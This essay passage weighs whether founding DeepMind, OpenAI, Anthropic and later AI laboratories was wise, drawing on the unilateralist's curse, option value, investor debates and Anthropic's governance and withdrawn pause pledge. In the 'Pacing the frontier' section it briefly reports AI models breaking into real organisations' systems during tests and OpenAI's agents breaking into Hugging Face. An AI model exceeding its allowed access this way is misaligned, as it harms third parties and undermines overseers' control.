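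Amodei had a safety reason for going fast. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could teach it through feedback. *What just happened?* adds, with less certainty, that he wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, and that Paul Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company.

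So both sides of the 2020 dispute wanted to build AI. By some accounts, Amodei felt misled by Altman and had not intended OpenAI to sell GPT-3 through Microsoft so quickly. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave a more general reason for leaving. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with their own vision should take colleagues they trust and carry it out.

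That advice is sensible in most industries, but among AGI laboratories it means that any serious disagreement about safety can produce another competitor. Musk and Sutskever have both since founded rival laboratories. Staying to object also had its problems. In the month Amodei left OpenAI, Google parted with the researcher Timnit Gebru in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

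### An invitation to invest

Anthropic announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million in funding, according to the title of its announcement, as listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘Anthropic’ directory*. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt joined it. Schmidt had called worries about AI overblown at the SpaceX meeting in 2015. A later investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave to many of the same causes as Tallinn and Moskovitz. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, and by Tallinn's account $500 million of it bought non-voting shares for Bankman-Fried's side. That was about 71% of everything the company had raised by then. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares.

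By 2021 the journal article on the unilateralist's curse had been out for five years, and these funders were about as likely as any investors to know of it. Tallinn had co-founded two institutes that study threats to humanity's survival, and Moskovitz's fortune had helped fund the Oxford institute whose researchers named the curse.

Anthropic also invited several people from the safety community to invest. One of them was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early digital currency in 1998 and has written about decision theory and AI risk for many years. He turned down the first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. In 2025, when the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, he explained on LessWrong that he had wanted to avoid adding to the risk of catastrophe. He hadn't wanted to signal that another laboratory was a good idea, or that he thought Anthropic's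 leaders were likely to be careful enough. He suspected that the company had sent the invitations partly to collect such endorsements.

He considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who worried about safety to hold it to account. But he recalled that the small investors would have invested through a shared vehicle whose manager held all the votes and wasn't known for worrying about AI. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He accepted this but pointed out that the company could have passed the votes through to the investors.

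These invitations were the closest thing to a poll in the three foundings, but they were a poor one, because a press release might name the investors who accepted but not those who declined. If Anthropic had asked ten people and seven had refused on safety grounds, an outsider would have seen three respected backers and no objections. Wei Dai's refusal did not become public until 2023. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's thinking from a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute", which argued that scale was most of what AI needed, and he thought it bad manners to discuss a private document in public.

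There is no known record of the founders asking anyone outside their group whether the laboratory should exist. Tallinn, who invested in it, has written that he hesitated because he might signal approval, and that he had a call about this with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, around that time. He hasn't said what they advised. No backer of DeepMind or OpenAI is known to have attempted as much consultation, but Tallinn was consulting about his own money, after the founders had decided to start the laboratory.

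### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn replied to the criticism on LessWrong in 2025. He described his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said he was open to improving it. He wrote that any improvement had to account for three points. Prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He gives more when he is richer. And his giving matters more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do well.

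The first of these is probably true of Tallinn's money and less so of his name. One critic argued that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people known for caring about safety seemed to endorse it, so a safety-minded investor contributed far more than money. Tallinn conceded that pointing to such investors plausibly helped with recruiting, though he wasn't sure. He guessed that the founders had wanted them mainly to keep venture capital's profit motive out of the early strategy. If he is right, his money did make a difference, by giving Anthropic a year or two to do research without hurrying to sell it.

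The third fact works less well when many donors rely on it at once. A later analysis of how such donors should invest, also on LessWrong, noted that much of the money they expect to give away is in Anthropic shares. If those shares soar, all these donors will be rich, and an extra dollar for safety research will do less good. The analysis concluded that donors starting afresh would put only a small fraction of their funds into Anthropic.

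An investor could also buy shares and criticise the company in public. The same critic doubted that this works, because a company can leave a hostile shareholder out of its next funding round, and because someone whose wealth depends on the firm stands to lose money by lobbying for strict regulation. Wei Dai also gave the second reason for refusing to invest, saying he wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said.

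Tallinn granted that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. On that view, "they would raise the money anyway" is a poor excuse, since everyone else who might refuse is saying the same thing. Wei Dai, whose work helped inspire the theory, declined the theory's support. He suspects that people reason too differently for it to apply, and he had relied on common-sense ethics instead. He has said he doesn't regret the decision, partly because he finds it hard to identify projects to fund that he is confident wouldn't do more harm than good.

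Tallinn admitted he was unsure even whether his effect on the world was positive or negative. When he imagines having declined, the world doesn't seem obviously better to him. He may well be right, because under the unilateralist's curse one refusal changes little when many others accept.

### The case for a third laboratory

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, two years after its founding. It expected AI to advance very quickly because computing power was growing and scaling up models made them more capable. Nobody knew how to train a very capable system to be reliably honest and harmless. Anthropic argued that safety research had to be experimental, and that many of the problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Somebody therefore had to do the research at a laboratory that owned large models and put safety first.

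Anthropic itself acknowledged the main danger, that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. But it thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It said that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

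Amodei has added two arguments over the years. One is the "race to the top", in which a careful company that does well forces its competitors to copy its standards. The other is that the technology will come regardless. In April 2025 he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

Part of the argument about research is well supported. *What just happened?*, which is hostile to Anthropic's strategy, singles out two pieces of its early work as scientifically valuable: Olah's effort to work out what individual parts of a neural network compute, and the finding that language models can mostly predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Much of Olah's early work used very small networks, which a university could have trained. The finding about language models did depend on large ones, because the ability improved with size.

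The same essay is much harsher about Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The paper's stated purpose was to work directly on making AI do what people intend, by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such general assistant was on the market, so the researchers had to build one before they could make it safe. That assistant was the predecessor of Claude, which now earns most of Anthropic's money. A defender can reply that OpenAI and DeepMind were building similar assistants at the same time, so the world would have had them anyway. But staff who considered themselves safety researchers led much of that work too, and each group could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

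The race to the top has a mixed record. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. The British government asked the leading companies to describe their own policies before its AI summit that autumn, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon had similar documents. Critics found the rules far weaker than those for aircraft or medical devices, which a regulator must approve before they can be sold. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic lobbied to remove the parts that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, though it spoke more favourably of the amended bill.

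Competitors were less willing to follow Anthropic when doing so cost them money. Within about two months of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI and Google had both signed military deals without equally strong guarantees.

In an exchange on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one person defended Anthropic by saying "AGI is coming whether you like it or not". Another answered "Nope", arguing that the companies could not carry on as they do if the public knew what people on LessWrong know. The critic also asked what good it does for Anthropic to build a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI's would have. The defender's best answer is that the two systems might not be equally deadly, but that defense depends on how much more careful Anthropic really is.

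### What critics said, and when

Hardly anyone objected in public in 2021 or 2022. *What just happened?* finds very few critical discussions of any AGI company before ChatGPT, and those it lists are about OpenAI. Prominent people in the safety community were advising engineers to apply to Anthropic. There was more doubt in private. Wei Dai had refused to invest, and another LessWrong commenter recalls being against Anthropic's creation at the time, though they now think it was a good choice. Ben Hoffman had found the same gap between private and public opinion about OpenAI four years earlier.

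The mood began to change in April 2023, when TechCrunch published details of a document Anthropic had shown to investors. The company wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best at the time, and it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Readers who had thought of Anthropic as a research laboratory with a modest product were surprised by these statements, which the company had evidently made to investors but not to them.

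The fullest attack on Anthropic's founders was a long 2025 essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which described them as, in effect, "moderate accelerationists". Its writer argued that they had shortened the time to dangerous AI twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a company that competed on capability. He thought nothing they had done for safety could make up for this. Google had been reluctant to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3, and began to do so only after ChatGPT. He guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

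Even if that guess is right, most of the acceleration happened before Anthropic existed, so it counts against the founders' earlier work more than against their decision to leave. The founding may have slowed OpenAI for a while by taking the people who had scaled GPT-3. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit years ago if he agreed with it. He gave few details, partly because some of what he knew was confidential.

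Another commenter made a better case for the company. He argued that when people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who care less about the danger, and that this slows progress only slightly, if at all. He thought only a very long delay would justify leaving the frontier to people who didn't care. This is a strong argument for having careful people at a frontier laboratory, but a weaker one for founding Anthropic, because the founders already worked at such a laboratory, OpenAI, which had fewer careful people in senior posts after they left.

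### Two laboratories or three

A further objection would apply to Anthropic however well it behaved. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that two laboratories in a race are safer than three. Each has a stronger incentive to spend on safety because it is more likely to win and benefit from that spending. If the competitors are equal, the chance of winning is one in two instead of one in three, which makes the incentive 1.5 times as strong. Two laboratories can also reach an agreement more easily than three, and someone who hopes to end the race has one fewer company to deal with.

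In the earlier arithmetic about pausing, two laboratories that are each 80% likely to stop at the critical moment have a 64% chance of both stopping. Adding a third laboratory that is also 80% likely to stop lowers the chance that all of them stop to 51%. If the third is 90% likely to stop, the chance returns to 64% only if its example also raises each of the others from 80% to a little over 84%.

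The calculation should also include the founders' departure. If losing them made OpenAI only 70% likely to stop, then even if Anthropic were certain to stop, its example would have to raise DeepMind's chance of stopping from 80% to about 91% to restore the original 64%. Readers who think the founders had no influence left at OpenAI by 2020 can ignore this correction, and the founders' own account of why they left suggests they had little.

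The objection weakens as the number of competitors grows. Going from five competitors to six cuts each one's chance of winning by only a sixth, and by 2026 Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies were also in the race. The commenter who came round to Anthropic made roughly this point in answer to a hypothetical question about whether humanity would be safer if OpenAI took Anthropic over by force. He thought not, because he trusted Anthropic's leaders more and the remaining competitors would keep the race going. Someone else doubted that fewer companies would be easier to stop, since one large company can be harder to shut down than two companies half its size.

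A person can consistently believe that founding Anthropic in 2021 was a mistake and that undoing it in 2026 would make things worse. A forced merger now would give Anthropic's staff, models and computers to a rival. In 2021 there were no such assets to transfer, and there were far fewer competitors at the frontier.

### Staying behind the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI forward. A LessWrong commenter who had discussed this with several employees reported that Moskovitz sincerely believed the company had an explicit policy against doing so. The employees said it had never been an explicit commitment, and at most described what the company was generally trying to do for a couple of years. They agreed it was odd that Moskovitz had understood it otherwise, and didn't know how that had happened. This account is second-hand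 and nobody has published the conversation, so we can't tell from it what the founders told Moskovitz.

The written record supports something between the two versions. In *Core Views*, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public only once the gap between it and the best available systems had narrowed. A reader could reasonably take this as a policy of following others to market, but Anthropic described only its past decisions and its wishes, and made no promise about future models.

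Anthropic did hold back for a time, and even *What just happened?* credits it with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Releasing Claude first might have brought Anthropic the success that made OpenAI famous. It is doubtful how much the world gained, since Anthropic's caution can have delayed the boom by about half a year at most, until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. As with the nineteen nations that decided against cooling the planet, the restraint lasted only until someone else acted.

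In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its competitors on most of the common tests. By then the old understanding, whatever it was, had lapsed. In autumn 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. He also thought the company's plans for investors centred on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and noted its warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

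Funders could have avoided the dispute by asking for the policy in writing when they invested. A founder who means to hold back loses little by signing such a clause, so a refusal would give the investor useful evidence about the founder's intentions.

### A company with a trust above it

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's charity turn into a business, and they started with a business that had safeguards built in. The first safeguard was its legal form, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against profit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic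 warns investors it may delay or give up opportunities for this purpose. The legal form therefore protects directors if they decide to stop, but doesn't require them to.

The second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of its directors. They were slow to use this power, and critics complained that the people they chose were known for building large companies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the board in early October. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investor. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so until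 the trustees filled the empty seat, Dario Amodei could break a deadlock between their directors and the rest.

None of the three made a career in AI safety, though Narasimhan comes from an industry whose regulators can refuse to approve a product. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

Anthropic changed the balance again when it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The seven founders now jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. The trust still elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) points out that public shareholders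 cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

Investors therefore have little power to push Anthropic into carelessness, which is an achievement for a company of its size. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman and asks who at Anthropic could say no. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors, like OpenAI's in 2023, would risk the staff siding with the chief executive.

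Anthropic's employees have a formal role in such a conflict because they get a special class of share with votes on certain matters. The number of these shares each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees could vote in a dispute, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to get their way. Tying votes to pledges may select for people who care about more than money, but they would still be judging the leaders they work for.

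The trust's agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the conditions for changing or dissolving it. Once most founders have left, their special share will lapse and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. thezvi expects this to happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's third safeguard was a promise, made in the first version of its scaling policy, to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Of all its safeguards, this came closest to preserving option value, because it committed the company in advance to pausing, and founders of a laboratory tend to overestimate how willing they will be to do that.

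Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company reasoned that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would set the pace. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month.

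The reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it made the promise in 2023. OpenAI and Google were already competing with it, and a promise to pause means something only if others might carry on. If the argument justifies dropping the pledge in 2026, it would have justified dropping it at any time when keeping it required Anthropic to give something up. The charitable reading is that the founders expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules within a few years, and they didn't.

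Some employees had been relying on the scaling policy. The employee who had joined in 2021 had listed the events that would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy and abolishing the trust without a good replacement. A critic asked whether version 3.0 counted as such a violation. He argued that if Anthropic can properly amend a rule as soon as it becomes too burdensome, the company never needs to violate it, and a promise to resign over violations protects very little.

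### Pacing the frontier

The company slowed some of its work that summer, though it had not pledged to do so. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August it said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses, like OpenAI's, were short and concerned faults that engineers could hope to repair.

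Anthropic believes a longer slowdown would need everyone to take part. On 4 June it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

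The signatories were describing the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where any one party can block joint restraint by refusing to take part. Each founding since 2010 had added another party able to refuse, and the letter's supporters at Anthropic and OpenAI worked for two of them. Still, no laboratory's staff had attempted as much before, since they were asking a government to restrain their own employers.

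Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

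If a year or two is worth so much, then bringing such models closer by a year or two did serious harm. A year lost earlier isn't quite equal to a year gained later, because researchers probably learn more in a year from powerful models than from weak ones. But Amodei's estimate makes it harder to dismiss critics who say his own scaling work may have lost that time. It also doesn't fit well with his remark the previous year that nobody could stop the bus.

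On the day of the listing he went further than the essay. He wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about competitors, though thezvi had read the filing a few weeks earlier as committing Anthropic to accept the embedded evaluators on its own and to do the rest only if the whole industry did. The listing-day promise closely resembles the one the company withdrew in February because competitors were moving ahead quickly, but he made this one in a message to the public, and no company policy commits Anthropic to it.

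Closing Anthropic would now be expensive. In 2021 the founders could have closed it for roughly the $124 million they had raised, and until Claude's release in March 2023 it would have left little behind except some papers. The company now employs about 5,300 people. Each founder's shares were worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease equipment, nearly all of it for computing, at about $895 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Some $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, and Anthropic must pay under its largest cloud contracts whether or not it uses the computers.

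## Would the two rules have given a timely warning?

A warning against founding a laboratory could make a difference only while stopping was still easy, as it was for Anthropic in 2021. A fair test of the two rules therefore has to use what people knew and had published when each laboratory started.

This restriction guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easy to predict once one knows it. Legg's Halloween slide of 2009 looks prophetic now, partly because hardly anyone remembers the other forecasts of the time. Shulman, who took the danger seriously, thought Legg far too confident. Hindsight can also make warnings look like false alarms because the catastrophe Legg feared hasn't happened, though the machines he worried about may still be to come. Until the results are known, one can judge the foundings only by how well the founders used the information they had.

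| Founding | Who could have done the same | Were their judgements independent? | Whom the founders asked | How reversible it looked | Rules in print | Did anyone invoke them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Perhaps four groups that wanted to build AGI | Hardly: most belonged to one small circle | Investors, about money | Very: a small and quiet start-up | Option value only | No record of it |
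| OpenAI, 2015 | Perhaps a dozen companies and rich or well-connected people | Partly: the founders shared a fear of Google, which their critics did not | Musk, then donors and recruits | Fairly: a charity with a planned veto on dangerous releases | Option value; the curse in a working paper | Not by name; Alexander came closest, after the launch |
| Anthropic, 2021 | A few teams able to train a model like GPT-3 | Hardly: the founders were close colleagues | Possible investors, after the decision | Cheap to close, but OpenAI had shown how fast that changes | Both, and the warning that they compound | Not by name; Wei Dai refused to invest on similar grounds |

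The numbers of parties are guesses, but they affect the result. If half of the variance in each party's error comes from a shared source, a single party goes ahead with the earlier act worth −1 16% of the time, at least one of four parties does so 37% of the time, and at least one of twelve 57% of the time. The pressure towards a mistaken founding was therefore probably greater in 2015 than in 2010.

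### DeepMind

The unilateralist's curse gives a founder reason to worry when others have considered the same act and decided against it. In 2010, most of the others who could have tried to build AGI had not considered it. Google had far more money than DeepMind, but most experts thought AGI was remote. If Google ignored the project because it looked hopeless, its inaction was not evidence that the project would be harmful.

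If the few groups that wanted AGI had voted, they would probably have approved some careful attempt, because each of them hoped to make one. The Singularity Institute might have objected to DeepMind's methods. People who had thought about AGI and decided not to pursue it would have had no vote, and there is no way to know how many there were.

Option value gave no strong reason to wait either. Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it, and Legg doubted that anyone could learn much about safety without getting closer to AGI. The company was also easy to close. In the earlier example with no rival, founding at once is better than waiting if the loss from closing the laboratory is less than 2.5, on a scale where the full harm is 10. DeepMind probably met that condition for three years. But in the example, founders also had to be about 94% sure that they would really stop,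 and there is no sign that DeepMind's founders wrote down what would make them stop.

So neither rule gave a timely warning against founding DeepMind. But option value did give a timely warning to settle in advance who could close the company and on what grounds. This became urgent before the Atari paper of December 2013 and the company's sale the following month. By then the idea of option value was almost forty years old, and it applied far more clearly to the sale than to the founding.

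### OpenAI

Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The working paper on the curse had been available since 2013, but they may well have missed it, since few entrepreneurs read unpublished philosophy. They didn't need the term to understand the problem, because anyone who has bid against others for a company knows that the highest bidder may simply be the one who overestimated its value the most.

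The speed of the objections is the best evidence that a warning was available. Alexander published his six days after the launch, and Hassabis wrote to Musk within a month. Neither relied on events after the founding, so either could have said the same in the summer of 2015 if someone had asked. They weren't fully independent, because Hassabis cited Alexander's essay, but they wrote from very different positions.

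The delay from asking others would have done little harm. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a year's delay loses 1 unit of value, so three months of consultation loses 0.25. A group that always goes ahead makes the right choice 60% of the time, so consulting is worthwhile if following the advice would make it right more than 62.5% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a rival takes the whole opportunity during those months, the threshold rises only to about 64%. Sutskever thought in early 2016 that the key ideas for AI were still missing, so a rival was unlikely to build AGI while Altman consulted people.

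OpenAI's founding looked more reversible than it was. Altman's plan, which OpenAI later published, gave the board a veto only over dangerous releases. But a competitor can affect Google without releasing anything dangerous, once Google learns that it exists.

For OpenAI, both rules would have given a timely warning to delay the founding for a few months and ask people with no part in the plan. The rules don't show what the answer would have been. DeepMind would have voted against a competitor whatever the merits, and the recruits would have voted for their new jobs. Most people who worried about AI may have been doubtful, but the main evidence is Ben Hoffman's 2017 account of his own conversations.

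### Anthropic

By 2021 the ideas were no longer new. Schubert and Garfinkel had explained how acting alone makes an irreversible choice worse, and Anthropic's backers were part of the community that produced this work. The founders had also watched OpenAI turn from a charity into a company with investors.

The principle of conformity might still have favoured Anthropic. Prominent people in the safety community soon encouraged engineers to work there, and hardly anyone objected in public. An open vote among them could easily have favoured the founders, but a secret ballot might have gone differently, since Wei Dai and at least one other person had doubts they did not publish at the time. The apparent agreement was also weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would have been, because of friendships and reliance on the same few experts.

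The case for exits was much clearer, and the founders partly acted on it. They set up a trust with power over the board, and the company later promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind, but that promise lasted less than two and a half years. So a warning about the company's design was available in time. Whether it was also a warning against founding the company depends on who would have voted and whether they could have voted privately.

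### Did any founder allow for the curse?

Someone who understands the curse can allow for it, and game theorists have argued that rational people will. The argument comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examined the rule that a jury may convict only if every member agrees. Under that rule, one juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others have voted to convict.

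Suppose six jurors must agree unanimously to convict. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other five vote to convict. If she assumes that they vote as they see it, the chance of guilt in that case is about 97%, so she should vote to convict against her own impression. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and larger juries may convict innocent people more often.

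The same mathematics applies to founders, because a group avoids a harmful initiative only if every member holds back, just as a jury convicts only if every juror agrees. If one of five potential founders likes an idea, and the other four have judged it honestly and held back, the same 70% accuracy gives only a 7% chance that the idea is good.

Everyone can make this calculation, so nobody can assume that the others will follow their first impressions. The method used earlier for the fifteen researchers gives a stable outcome in which each founder with a favourable impression goes ahead about 42% of the time. A bad initiative then happens 49% of the time, compared with 83% if everyone follows their first impression and 16% under a majority vote. A good initiative fails to happen 18% of the time.

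Real people do some of this reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), volunteers in groups of three or six each received a private clue. Under the unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue indicated innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well. Unlike a founder, the volunteers knew how many others were voting and what the rules were.

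None of the surviving records shows a founder reasoning like this. Altman nearly did the opposite in the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, where he started from the belief that somebody would build AI anyway. In the simple model, a founder's choice makes no difference in that case, because the initiative happens regardless. To allow for the curse, Altman would have had to imagine that Google and everyone else had studied the idea and decided against it, and then ask whether he still wanted to go ahead.

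He had a reason to skip the exercise, since the model assumes that it doesn't matter who builds AI, and he thought it did. But a founder who rejects that assumption can't also claim that rational people will already have corrected for the curse, because the correction depends on the same assumption.

### Where caution has a good record, and where it doesn't

Stuart Armstrong's 2012 technical report dealt with identical parties facing the unilateralist's curse. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often handle the problem in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless. The curse implies that each entrepreneur will probably fail,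 but society may still be better off because he tried.

Armstrong names three exceptions: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. He writes that future AI combines all three. In 2010 and 2015, a new AGI laboratory did not have to pass anything like a drug trial. Armstrong also criticises virologists who relied on reviews by colleagues who shared their priorities to answer worries about making flu viruses more dangerous. OpenAI's planned board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever would have had a similar weakness.

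His distinction between large and small companies is less helpful. He thinks large technology companies need to worry about the curse more than small ones, because regulators can more easily deal with a small company's product after it appears. All three laboratories began small, so their founders could have felt exempt, but the laboratories later gained a large company's reach through Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The article appeared in 2016, too late to warn the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI but well before Anthropic was founded.

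A broader objection is that acting alone has often been good for the world. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gives examples such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of acting alone already discourage people from doing it, so another rule favouring conformity would mostly slow progress. The essay advises people who want to stop something to argue from specific harms instead.

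That advice is sound, and OpenAI's early critics followed it. The historical examples are less relevant, because Schindler and Tubman took great risks themselves to rescue particular people, while an AGI laboratory puts everyone at risk. The essay also claims that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. That claim fits AGI poorly, since people who said they wanted to protect humanity started three of the leading laboratories.

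Readers of the essay disagreed about whether technology has changed the question. One argued that if the machine gun's inventor hadn't invented it, somebody else would have done so slightly later and history would have been much the same, but that an invention that could end humanity is different. Another replied that people in every age have thought their own inventions uniquely dangerous. Both may be right, because humanity's survival of many past inventions is weak evidence that it will survive every future one.

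Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have made the world better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

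They offer several reasons why acting alone may look wiser in hindsight than it was. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia for sport in 1859 and started a rabbit plague. Humanity may also have been lucky. If the benefits of science are in effect one large bet that many people joined, a single good result could make thousands of rash decisions look wise.

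Or perhaps earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the pressure to conform. In that case, removing the curse helps only where that pressure has gone. AGI research in 2010 was a mixed case. Academics hid their interest for fear of looking like cranks, and this fear kept people from acting, though it had little to do with danger. By December 2015 a group could announce a billion-dollar AGI laboratory and get friendly press coverage. The historical objection therefore has some force for DeepMind and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic.

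### False alarms

A rule that warns against everything is of little use, so it matters how the two rules treat similar acts. The earliest was the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, when a few enthusiasts set out to build AI without asking the many people it would affect. The unilateralist's curse was a reason for concern, but option value hardly was, because the institute was a tiny charity that could close at any time.

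The institute never built AGI, so on that measure the concern was a false alarm. But its prize encouraged Legg, and its conference helped DeepMind's founders find their first large investor. It also did more than almost anyone to get people to study the danger. After 25 years, nobody can say with confidence whether founding it was good for the world. Concern about Goertzel's OpenCog looks more like a plain false alarm, because OpenCog aimed at AGI in the same years but others had passed it by 2015.

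Musk's xAI is the clearest case for a warning. In March 2023, Musk started the company and signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI in July. Writing for Fortune that month, Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build superintelligent AI. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023), and he was now founding xAI to compete with OpenAI.

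Musk did not strictly contradict himself by signing the letter and starting xAI, because the company had no model to stop training. A pause would also have helped a late starter catch up. But both rules gave a warning against founding it, because several companies were already competing, Musk had publicly supported restraint, and OpenAI's history showed how hard it is to change a laboratory later. xAI has since released another chatbot, Grok, and has made it harder for other companies to refuse military work, because the Pentagon can turn to Musk instead. Nobody has shown that founding xAI made a catastrophe more or less likely.

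Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is harder to judge. It said its only product would be a safe superintelligence. A laboratory that sells nothing and publishes little reveals less to competitors and has no customers to keep, so option value gives a weaker warning than it does for xAI. The curse gives a fairly strong warning, because the company added another competitor and outsiders don't know whom its founders consulted. Little is publicly known about what it has done since. A 2025 news report listed in *‘Anthropic’ directory* said that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it, which would give Google's parent a stake in another rival to its own laboratory.

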